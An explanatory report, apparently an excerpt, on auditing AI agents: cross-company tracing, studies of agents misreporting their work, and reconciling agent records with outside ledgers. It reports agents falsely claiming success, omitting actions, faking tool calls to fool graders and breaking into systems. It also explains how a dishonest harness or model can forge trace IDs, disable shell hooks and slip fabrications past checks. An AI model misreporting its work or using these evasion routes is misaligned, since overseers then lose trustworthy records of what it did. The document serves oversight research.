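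Distributed tracing joins these records by sending identifiers along with each request. Engineers have long used it to find slow or failing parts of large websites, and agent platforms have adopted it.

### Traces and spans

A trace records the work that follows from one original request. It consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has an identifier, a start time and an end time. Every span except the first also includes the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it, so software can arrange the spans in a tree.

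Participants normally send their finished spans to a store, not to each other. With the request itself they pass on only the identifiers, a step called context propagation. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the organisation that sets many of the web's technical rules, defines an HTTP header for this purpose. One of its examples is:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

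| Part | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | Version | The format of the other fields |
| `0af7…319c` | Trace ID | The whole trace. It has 16 bytes, preferably random, and normally stays the same throughout |
| `b7ad6b7169203331` | Parent ID | The caller's current span. Each participant that records a span replaces it |
| `01` | Flags | `01` if the caller may have recorded its part, `00` if it didn't |

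A second header, `tracestate`, can carry data from up to 32 tracing systems. It keeps only each system's latest position, and participants can shorten it, so it isn't a reliable list of everyone who handled the request.

### One request across three companies

Suppose a user asks company A's agent to arrange a trip. The agent delegates the flight to company B's agent, which calls a booking tool that company C runs. With span identifiers shortened to two characters, a complete trace might look like this:

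| Span | Operation | Recorded by | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | A's agent works on the user's request | A | None |
| `b2` | A's agent asks B's agent for a flight | A | `a1` |
| `c3` | B's agent handles the request | B | `b2` |
| `d4` | B's agent calls the booking tool | B | `c3` |
| `e5` | The tool makes the booking | C | `d4` |

The identifiers travel as follows:

1. The user's request arrives without a `traceparent`, so A generates a trace ID and starts span `a1`.
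2. A's agent starts span `b2` and sends B the request, with the trace ID and `b2` in the header.
3. B keeps the trace ID and starts span `c3`, with `b2` as its parent. To call the tool, it starts `d4` and puts that identifier in the outgoing request.
4. C starts span `e5`, with `d4` as its parent.

Someone who collects the spans from all three companies can follow the parent links from the booking back to the user's request. Each call between companies also produces two spans, one from the caller and one from the company called.

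The tree shows what led to the booking, but not who authorised it. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes passing along the identifier of the user who delegated authority. The identifier would go in "baggage", a separate field for an application's own data, because Trace Context bans personal information from its two headers. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards. They also point out that delegation can branch and merge. A span has only one parent, so if two agents jointly cause an action, the tree alone can't show both.

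### The standards in late 2026

Trace Context became a W3C standard in February 2020. Two related specifications were still drafts in August 2025, according to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025). One covers baggage, and the other updates Trace Context so that a reply can also carry identifiers.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies much of the software that creates spans and publishes conventions for naming their contents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is labelled "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Two providers may therefore use different field names for the same kind of tool call. Their spans can still be linked because the identifiers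 follow the W3C format, but an investigator may have to convert the other field names to a common set.

The July 2026 version of MCP specifies where the identifiers go. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in the `_meta` part of each message. Local servers receive this field, although they receive no HTTP headers. Some MCP libraries already used these names, but according to the Model Context Protocol proposal to standardise them, another library might add a prefix to `traceparent`, which would break the links.

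The fields are optional, so an untraced tool call is still valid. Library support doesn't guarantee a record either. Kludex (2026) describes tracing for MCP's Python library that creates one span when the client sends a call and another when the server handles it, but the library records neither span until the developer configures OpenTelemetry.

Agents from different companies can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025. That year's A2A guidance recommended but didn't require passing on the W3C headers. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes an agent framework that passes them on automatically, so both agents' spans share a trace ID.

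Google's *A2A Extensions* describes another option, in which the called agent returns a trace of its own steps. Each step is a tool call or a call to another agent, whose trace can be nested inside. Company A could then follow B's work without access to B's systems. But B would write the trace itself and could leave out a step.

*HANSARD*, citing a paper from April 2026, criticises MCP for having no audit function and A2A for offering only a correlation identifier. The trace fields in the July version of MCP partly address this by making records easier to join, but they don't require anyone to keep records.

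### How does a trace lose its parts?

Many operators record only a sample of traces to save money. If services A, B and C each independently keep a random 10% of requests, all three will keep the same request only once in 1,000. If B and C follow A's choice, one trace in ten can be complete, and the other nine leave no spans. A can pass on its choice through the flag in `traceparent`, but W3C treats the flag as a recommendation. A service under heavy load may skip traces that its caller marked for recording, and some systems wait for a request's outcome before deciding whether to keep its trace.

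A service without tracing software can be missing from a trace or split it in two. If the service forwards the `traceparent` header unchanged, the next span lists the last traced caller as its parent, so the tree looks complete even though it omits the service in between. If the service drops the header, the next participant starts a new trace, and the two parts share no trace ID.

syn-zhu (2026) describes a dropped header in a proposed fix for kagent, a platform for running agents. Its controller, which relayed requests to agents, discarded HTTP headers including `traceparent`. The fix would let a gateway reach the agents directly, and would also configure their Python software to read the header.

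A participant can also restart a trace deliberately. W3C requires a new `traceparent` when the incoming one is invalid and lets services restart traces for privacy. It asks them to do this sparingly, because each restart breaks the link between the records before and after it.

Background work can also easily lose its link to the original trace. If an MCP server runs a tool call as a long task, its software has to save the original trace identifiers with the task and restore them when the work starts. Otherwise the later spans may begin a new trace. The client's progress requests don't necessarily connect those spans to the original trace, since the requests may belong to other spans or traces.

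An investigator can't rely on the connection to regroup the requests, because the July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a client send unrelated requests over one connection. Some tools return an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model includes in later calls. MCP recommends this method for applications that need to remember something between calls. These identifiers could help reconnect a broken trace if the log contains the calls' arguments.

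### What a missing span reveals

If B loses span `d4` from the flight example, C's span `e5` still gives `d4` as its parent, so anyone with both companies' records can tell that a span is missing. Engineers call `e5` an orphan. If B also loses `c3`, `e5` still points only to `d4`, and nobody can tell from the identifiers how many spans stood between `d4` and `b2`.

If `e5` is missing instead, no other span refers to it. Span `d4` shows that B's agent made a call, but the trace would look the same if C had never installed tracing software. A reader who knows that C normally records such calls has reason to investigate.

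Suppose B's agent also cancels the user's hotel through a script with no tracing. Neither the script nor the hotel's system creates a span, so nothing in the trace shows the cancellation. The trace can still contain all five flight spans with every link intact. Links lead from child to parent, and Trace Context doesn't record how many children a span should have. B could add a count of outgoing calls to each span, but the count would include the cancellation only if the counting software detected it.

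An orphan can therefore prove that a trace is incomplete, but a trace without orphans may still lack whole branches.

### Measurements from ordinary services

*Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) examines traces that Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, published from ordinary online services rather than agents. Discarding every trace with an inconsistency would have left about 58% of the 2021 dataset and 86% of the 2022 dataset. Using redundant information in the data raised the share that could be reconstructed accurately to 84% and 99%.

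These percentages measure whether traces are consistent, not how much they cover. One wrong identifier can make a trace inconsistent even if no call is missing. The repaired traces may still omit some of what happened, because an unrecorded branch does not necessarily make a trace inconsistent.

*Lifting the Veil on Meta's Microservice Architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) reports that many branches in Meta's traces ended early because of rate limits, dropped records or services without tracing, such as databases. The researchers could recover only a few of these branches, mainly ones known to end at a database. Deeper branches were more likely to be cut short. If agent traces follow the same pattern, a sub-agent's tool calls will be missing more often than the main agent's.

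Alibaba and Meta could each set rules for their own services. When an agent works across several companies, no central authority can set rules for all the services it uses, so its traces could well be less complete.

### Can one company trust another's identifiers?

A service may have good reason not to trust a trace ID from another service. W3C warns that if a public service continues every trace it receives, an attacker could flood it with tracing work or reuse trace IDs until the monitoring data is useless. The service could instead start a new trace and record the caller's identifiers in its first span, which would keep the two traces linked without letting the caller control the service's tracing.

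A dishonest harness can also misuse the identifiers, because Trace Context doesn't include a signature. It can:

- send a request with a new trace ID, so that a search for the original one won't find it
- attach the request to another user's trace, if it knows that trace's ID
- set the flag to `00`, so that services which follow the flag may record no span.

An audit log should therefore cover every request, whatever the flag's value. Investigators should search by account or access key as well as by trace ID.

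Even if the identifiers are accurate, the records have to come from several owners, which *HANSARD* lists as the model provider, the maker of the agent framework, the tool provider and the company that deployed the agent. Any of them might refuse to share its records to protect trade secrets or other customers' data, or to avoid blame. Some records may also have expired. *HANSARD* notes that the EU AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, which is short compared with many lawsuits.

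It proposes that each organisation publish its own log's fingerprints and disclose the contents only under legal process. The fingerprints take little storage, so they can be kept for years and an investigator could still check an old entry against them. But they can't restore deleted contents or reveal unlogged actions.

### Signing and matching at each boundary

Signed context would make forgery harder. Before sending the flight request, A could sign the trace ID, span `b2`, B's name, the time and a hash of the request. B would check the signature and keep it. An outsider without A's key could no longer attach a request to A's trace, and A would find it hard to deny having sent the flight request. The parent ID changes at each step, so B would sign its own request to C.

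A signature doesn't stop A from sending a second request without any context. To prevent this, B would have to reject unsigned requests, so that A couldn't use B's agent without giving B signed evidence. Even then, A could sign a misleading trace ID, and B could delete the evidence.

The two companies can also compare their records of the calls between them. Suppose A's log lists 120 requests to B in one week, B's log lists 123 that used A's access key, and 118 of them match. The five requests that appear only in B's log may be missing from A's, or someone else may have used A's key. The two that appear only in A's log may never have reached B, or B's log may have left them out. The companies could compare identifiers, times and keyed hashes without showing each other the contents.

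Retries make records harder to match. When a connection to a remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) server breaks before the reply arrives, the protocol requires the client to resend the request with a new request ID. One intended booking can then produce two entries in the tool's log, and possibly two bookings. Request IDs can also repeat, because MCP only forbids a client from reusing an ID while the request that carries it is awaiting a reply. Matching on a trace ID combined with a separate span ID for each attempt is safer.

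Matching covers only the calls that the two companies make to each other. A can't check B's calls to C unless B or C shares its records.

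## How often do agents misreport what they did?

When an agent finishes a task, it usually sends the user a short summary of what it did, and many users read only that. The model writes this summary, which is separate from the harness's log and any outside record, and nothing ensures that the actions it describes took place.

Several studies from 2026 compared agents' summaries of their work with evidence of what the agents had done. Most used the harness's log as that evidence, so they can't reveal errors that appear in both the summary and the log.

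### What can a record of actions settle?

| Misreport | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claims an action it never took | It reports pushing code to a server, but ran no such command | A complete record of actions |
| The agent leaves out an action it took | It deletes a file and doesn't mention it | A complete record of actions, plus a judgement about which ones matter |
| The agent claims a success it didn't achieve | It reports a payment that never went through | A check of the resulting state |

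*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes examples from a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. In one, an agent booking flights clicked "Pay" and claimed to see a payment confirmation, but no tool output contained one and the page still showed the payment form. The agent then added two flights to a calendar as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete. A record of the agent's actions would contain the click, but only the booking site's data would show whether the payment had gone through.

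In another test, an agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached. The tool call that sent the email had no attachment, so the record of the call was enough to refute the claim.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. The files in each of the five tasks fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In the prompts, the researchers also asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

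The test was lenient, because a file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model then judged how the agent's final reply and report had dealt with the gap:

| Account of an incomplete review | Runs | Share of the 774 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
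| Left the gap undisclosed | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues count the first two rows as misleading. By that measure, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading report also varied by model. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but it failed to disclose the gap in another 66%.

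Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that read something from every file. The lenient test probably missed some false claims, because 18% of the runs it counted as complete had read less than half of the lines.

A missing log entry can refute a claimed action only if the log would have recorded that action. In this experiment, agents often handed files to subagents, and the harnesses stored the subagents' activity separately. Smyth and colleagues added those records before counting. Without them, a truthful claim to have read every file could have looked false.

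### What do summaries leave out?

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who chose to share their logs. In the 5,115 sessions where the agent's final message could be compared with its tool calls, the message mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims.

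This doesn't mean that agents misreported 91% of their work, because a message that listed every action would be as long as the log, and few users would want to read it. The average also counts a routine file read the same as a forced push or a recursive deletion. Leaving out one of the dataset's 1,148 commands that looked irreversible matters far more than leaving out a routine file read.

In about 5% of the claims, the agent said it had *not* done something, such as change a configuration file. The researchers accepted such a claim if no log entry mentioned the named file. But a script could have changed the file without leaving an entry, so the reliability of this check depends on how complete the log is.

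They also found agents claiming actions that were missing from the log. One agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but its log contained only commands for inspecting an automated test run and reading files. Another reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files.

### Claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of a simulated customer-service system. Eight models made 9,876 attempts at tasks such as changing a flight or refunding a purchase, and 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, or 36%, the agent told the customer that it had succeeded. A program identified these claims from their wording, and its labels matched a human reader's in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

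Real coding sessions gave a similar percentage, although it measures something different. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, at most one per session. One researcher checked each report against the session's records, and another verified the result. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

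Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. Of these, 235 (69%) overstated the success of the work. Only 13 (4%) misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed.

In one such case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had done all of this, but it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. In another, an agent reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the health check had been on the old version.

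If these cases are typical, even a complete record of actions would settle only a minority of disputes on its own. A record that also contained results and exact destinations would settle more, including the upload to the wrong repository. But the cases may not be typical, because users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a file the agent never opened.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

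The largest study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's conduct. It found 16,118 episodes, 22.58% of which involved inaccurate self-reports. That is about 3,640 episodes, and since one session can contain several, at most 18% of sessions contained such an episode.

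The other headline figures also change a great deal with the denominator:

| Study | Headline figure | The same data with another denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading | 54.6% of all runs |
| Advani | 35.6% of failed customer-service runs ended in a claim of success | 6.2% of all runs |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% of reports had an unfaithful claim | About 21% of individual claims |
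| Tang and colleagues | 22.6% of episodes involved an inaccurate self-report | At most 18% of sessions |

The 21% is an estimate derived from the accuracy scores Yang and colleagues give for two automatic detectors on 2,356 claims. They don't state the figure themselves.

Tang and colleagues could count only misreports that a developer noticed and challenged. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated more severe failures as harder to notice. The researchers also collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit, of which 679 (10.3%) involved an agent misreporting its actions. They warn that this percentage isn't an estimate of how often agents misreport.

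Inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data in April 2026 than in February 2025. But the number of episodes per user message fell, so misreports may not have become more common. The rise in share also wasn't statistically significant for code editors or command-line tools alone.

The rate of false success claims also varies by task. In Advani's data, 45% of failures on airline tasks ended in a false claim of success, compared with 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may have discouraged false claims, but telecom was the only set of tasks with one, and it had just 15 cases. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, the figure was 76%, counting only agent designs that sometimes admitted failure and only runs in which they stated an outcome.

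Smyth and colleagues made their review tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims. Their 80% figure therefore describes long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be applied to everyday requests.

Human and model judges can disagree widely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 claims that their model judge had also assessed. The model judged 67% of them to be supported by the log, and the human coder 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

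Advani tested five models as judges of whether an agent had succeeded. The best scored 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Confident closing messages tended to mislead the judges. The judge in Smyth and colleagues' study had an easier task, because it received a computed list of the files the agent had and hadn't read.

The studies of real sessions also overlap. Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and it also supplied more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions. Yang and colleagues found their disputed claims by starting from Tang and colleagues' annotations. The three studies therefore don't independently confirm each other, and they provide little evidence about agents that do other kinds of work.

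### What do the laboratories report?

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that analysed the card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

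That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 did much worse in Smyth and colleagues' experiment. It falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs, or 74% of the runs in which it had missed a file. This is probably because a failing test produces an error message that the model can report, whereas nothing reminds it of a file it never opened. A low rate of misreporting failed tests is therefore weak evidence about how often a model will misreport missed files.

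Smyth and colleagues also report that, according to Anthropic's card for Opus 5, the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This finding is related to misreporting, but it doesn't measure how accurately the model describes its own work.

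OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. Readers also need to know how large a test was, and two Stanford researchers complained to Fortune (2026) that the card omits the number of items in its hallucination benchmark.

### Error, lost context or training?

A false report can be an honest mistake. The agent that reported a healthy deployment had a real health check but attached it to the wrong version. Agents can also lose track of earlier work or repeat a subagent's error. Tang and colleagues attribute about 4% of all their episodes to lost context. The cause of 48% of the inaccurate self-reports could not be determined from the logs.

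The agent's original plan may also influence its summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final message resembled the plan rather than its actions. An agent that planned to run the tests but didn't might still report running them. They note that their data can't explain the pattern, and that the pattern isn't evidence of intent.

Training may encourage false reports if it rewards work that only looks finished. A grader that reads only the summary could give a confident false claim the same score as completed work, and could penalize an agent for admitting that part of the task is unfinished. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for false claims by its o3 model. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

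The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. The training may have helped without solving the problem, but the experiment didn't include o3 for comparison. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that if the training tasks were easy enough that a model always did the work it reported, it may never have learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming it. Their experiment doesn't test either explanation.

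A mismatch between what an agent reports and what it did is not enough to show that it meant to deceive. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provides much stronger evidence of deliberate deception than an inaccurate summary would. Smyth and colleagues relate that the research organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a grader to inspect those transcripts and were testing ways to tamper with them. A study that used the same transcripts as its record of what happened could have accepted the faked calls as real.

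## How much does comparing an agent's record with an outside record catch?

An investigator who suspects that a transcript contains faked or missing tool calls can check it against a record written outside the harness. Software reconciles the two records by matching their entries and listing any that appear in only one. How much this catches depends on both the matching rules and the second record.

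### How the matching works

1. **Split.** The software divides both records into comparable units, such as one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call or one tool output.
2. **Normalise.** It removes differences of format, such as extra spaces or the order of fields.
3. **Match.** It pairs units that share an identifier. Without identifiers, it pairs units with the same content and uses their times to choose between identical ones. No unit can be in two pairs.
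4. **List the leftovers.** A unit that only the outside record holds may be an omission from the agent's record. A unit that only the agent's record holds may be a fabrication.

Suppose an agent's record shows one run of the command `pytest tests`, with the output "12 passed". The outside record shows two runs, with the outputs "2 failed, 10 passed" and "1 failed, 11 passed". The harness omitted one run and changed the output of the other. If the software lets each unit match only once, one command and both outputs in the outside record have no match, and neither does "12 passed" in the agent's record. If a unit could match more than once, both outside commands would match the single logged one, and the comparison would miss the omitted command.

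Shared identifiers make matching records much easier. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier in its session transcript and repeats it in separate log files. A call that appears in the log files but not the transcript can suggest that someone tampered with the transcript. But both records come from OpenClaw, and comparing them would not reveal a call missing from both.

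In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) made 96 damaged copies of the records of 48 short runs, half without the first tool call and half without any. Comparing the records with a list from the component that ran the tools flagged all 96 damaged copies and none of the 48 intact records. Simpler checks caught fewer. A format check accepted all 96 copies, and a check for the tools each task required flagged 48, because the other tasks didn't require any. Comparing repeated runs of the same task didn't help, since the same calls were missing from each. The record and the list came from the same process, so the test doesn't show what happens when both lack the same call.

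### Three interceptors and a fidelity score

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose reconciliation for agents that investigate faults in a company's computer systems. The agent writes its own account of each step, while three interceptors keep separate logs:

- A wrapper around each local MCP server logs every request and reply.
- A hook in Bash, a common command shell, logs each command just before it runs.
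- A background program logs files that appear, change or disappear.

After the session, a script checks that every intercepted call has a matching step in the agent's account, and vice versa. It also compares tool names and inputs. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn.

The script then calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1 from the coverage of MCP calls and shell commands, the share of matching tool names, and the rates of fabricated and hidden calls. This score differs from the Record Fidelity of Nian and colleagues. Vispute and Kadam don't specify how to weight the parts, so a score of 0.9 could reflect a few hidden calls or a few wrong tool names, and an auditor would need to see the parts separately to tell which.

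Vispute and Kadam outline how they would evaluate the score but report no results. The shell hook particularly needs testing. They state that the agent can't disable it, but a Bash script can clear this type of hook for itself with one short command. A Python script can also start other programs without using Bash. None of the three interceptors logs network traffic, so an upload from inside a script could go unrecorded by all of them.

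### Matching without identifiers

Operating-system events don't normally contain a tool call's identifier. *AgentSight* describes a system that uses three clues to link them to the model's replies:

- **Process ancestry:** the process that caused the event descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the event happens within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply.
- **Arguments:** a filename, web address or command from the reply also appears in the system call.

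In one *AgentSight* case study, a web page with hidden instructions led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. The system captured the whole chain and merged its 521 events into 37. *AgentSight* reports three case studies but doesn't measure how often the system links events correctly. Timing is a weak clue when an agent runs several commands at once, or when a command keeps running long after the reply.

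Scheduled jobs are even harder to link to the agent, because the process that runs them doesn't descend from it. Following the agent's subprocesses, as Bühler and colleagues' recorder AgentSpy also does, can't establish the link.

In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) label each exchange with the model. The label passes to the processes that result, to any file they write, and to any process that later opens or runs that file. In two staged attacks, the system used these labels to trace a scheduled script and a poisoned instruction file back to the exchanges that had produced them. It slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

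Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but they didn't test it on these attacks. They also haven't measured how often their own labels are wrong. If many programs read one labelled file, the label could spread to work that had little to do with the agent.

### Can a careful reader manage without a second record?

Dai and colleagues did the most thorough test of reconciliation for agents and also tested the alternatives. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks, with a seven-minute limit per run. They used Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 140 runs each, and GPT-5.5 for 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

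An audit of sixteen frameworks found no record that an outsider could check. The researchers also made one harness, aider, falsify its records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence stating that every test had passed. All 28 falsified records passed a hash chain check.

The researchers then tested whether readers could spot a false record. They copied 115 genuine records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They refined these changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could no longer reliably identify the altered one. Readers saw one version at a time.

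| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean records as suspicious. Sonnet 5 was better at distinguishing altered records from clean ones, but it still missed half of the alterations.

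Omissions were particularly hard to spot. Asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. These results fit the proof about identical logs. The invented sentence was easier to spot. Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 records that contained it, probably because they had no test output to support it.

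The records were still useful for identifying what the agent had been working on. The three models used them to name the correct software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But each model overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of its evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words.

### Adding an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that the harness can't write to. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. On the environment side, other software logs each process that starts and each file that changes.

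One check looks for omissions, which are messages in the ledger that are missing from the harness's record. The reverse check looks for fabrications and rewrites, which are text in the record that never appeared in the ledger. For each record format, the researchers wrote 15 to 26 lines of code to split the record into units. They also listed exemptions for text that a harness can legitimately add.

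They tested the checks on records they had written no splitting rules for, reading each record alone, as an auditor would. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they also finalized every rule and exemption before the first run.

| Runs | Omissions found | Fabrications found | Rewrites found | All alterations found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, after later exemptions |
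| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two harnesses added later | 21 of 21 | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last row includes a correction for opencode, one of the added harnesses. The planned script found only three of the eight omissions because it couldn't properly read opencode's database export. It found all eight after the researchers decoded the export.

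The reverse check flagged all 199 clean records when the researchers compared them with ledgers from different tasks, so the absence of false alarms in the GPT-5.5 runs wasn't due to rules too loose to flag anything. But 84 records are too few to rule out occasional false alarms. Even if the runs were independent, a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5% would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none in 84 records.

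The proxy typically added about one millisecond to a model call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check, but would have taken up only 1.08 times as much without repeated copies of the same file.

These results are much better than any reader's, but they cover only the messages, tool arguments and tool outputs that passed between the harness and the model, which is narrower than a complete record of actions. The two checks don't match the ledger's process and file entries against the harness's record, because that record generally has no entries for them. If a logged command started a script that uploaded a file, both checks could pass even though the harness's record didn't show the upload.

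The tasks were also short and all involved code, and only one operator ran them. A session lasting several days, with subagents and dozens of tools, could produce legitimate mismatches that these rules don't anticipate.

### The tool calls that SWE-agent dropped

The same comparison found the gap in SWE-agent's unaltered records. In its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the record. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model sent several at once, and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

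With its preset thresholds, the omission check flagged 15 of the 19 runs with real omissions (79%), compared with 97% of the staged omissions in the GPT-5.5 runs on the same three harnesses. Nineteen runs is a small sample, but the difference suggests that staged tests may overstate how well the check works.

One weakness is that the ledger doesn't match text of fewer than 20 characters, so it logged short commands such as `cat TICKET.md` without checking for them in the record. It would also skip `rm -rf src`, which deletes a folder and has only 10 characters. A reconciliation meant to find missing actions should match every command, however short, by its identifier or its position in the sequence.

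Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with the ledger and found 33 with discrepancies that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of those 33 records.

### Why do honest records fail to match?

Before exemptions, 227 of the 365 unaltered records had at least one discrepancy, and most of these were harmless. For example, a harness may shorten a long output before sending it to the model but keep the full text in its record. It may also store its own error messages in a form that looks like the model's words.

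The most common problem was a run's final tool output. A harness normally sends each output back to the model through the proxy, which records it in the ledger. If the run ends first, the final output is in the harness's record but never passes through the proxy, so it looks fabricated.

With only the exemptions named in advance, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean DeepSeek records, or 32%. SWE-agent's final outputs accounted for 27 of the 37. The researchers had already exempted final outputs for Cline, another harness, and after reading the records they extended the exemption to SWE-agent and one other harness. This and a change for aider reduced the false alarms to one, but that isn't a fair estimate, because the researchers had used the same records to revise the rules. The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, though an auditor who meets an unfamiliar format may at first get a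 false-alarm rate closer to 32%.

Each exemption also means a false entry can go undetected. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output. The last test result is often what matters most to the user. The environment-side record can show whether that test process failed, but not what it printed.

### What happens when someone knows the rules?

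Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the matching rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 records without being detected. The reverse check caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record.

The check had verified only that the text appeared in the ledger, not how many times. If the model truthfully reported "All tests pass" in the morning, a dishonest harness could add the same sentence after a failed test in the afternoon without the check detecting it.

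The researchers repaired the check by letting each ledger entry match only one unit in the record, except for repeated tool outputs, which some harnesses legitimately store twice. They set this rule after the first 50 attempts and told the attacking model about it before the next 50. The repaired check caught all 50 of the later attempts, including 19 repeated sentences. But it also flagged 2 of 21 clean Cline records, while the original check had flagged none. The detection figures in the table come from the original check, not the repaired one.

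The reverse check also does not cover the user's prompts, because it has no second record to compare them with. A fabricated instruction in those prompts could make an unauthorised action look like one the user had requested.

### Why record both the model and the environment?

A harness can give the model the same false information that it writes in its own record. The ledger then records that information as it passes through the proxy, so the two records agree.

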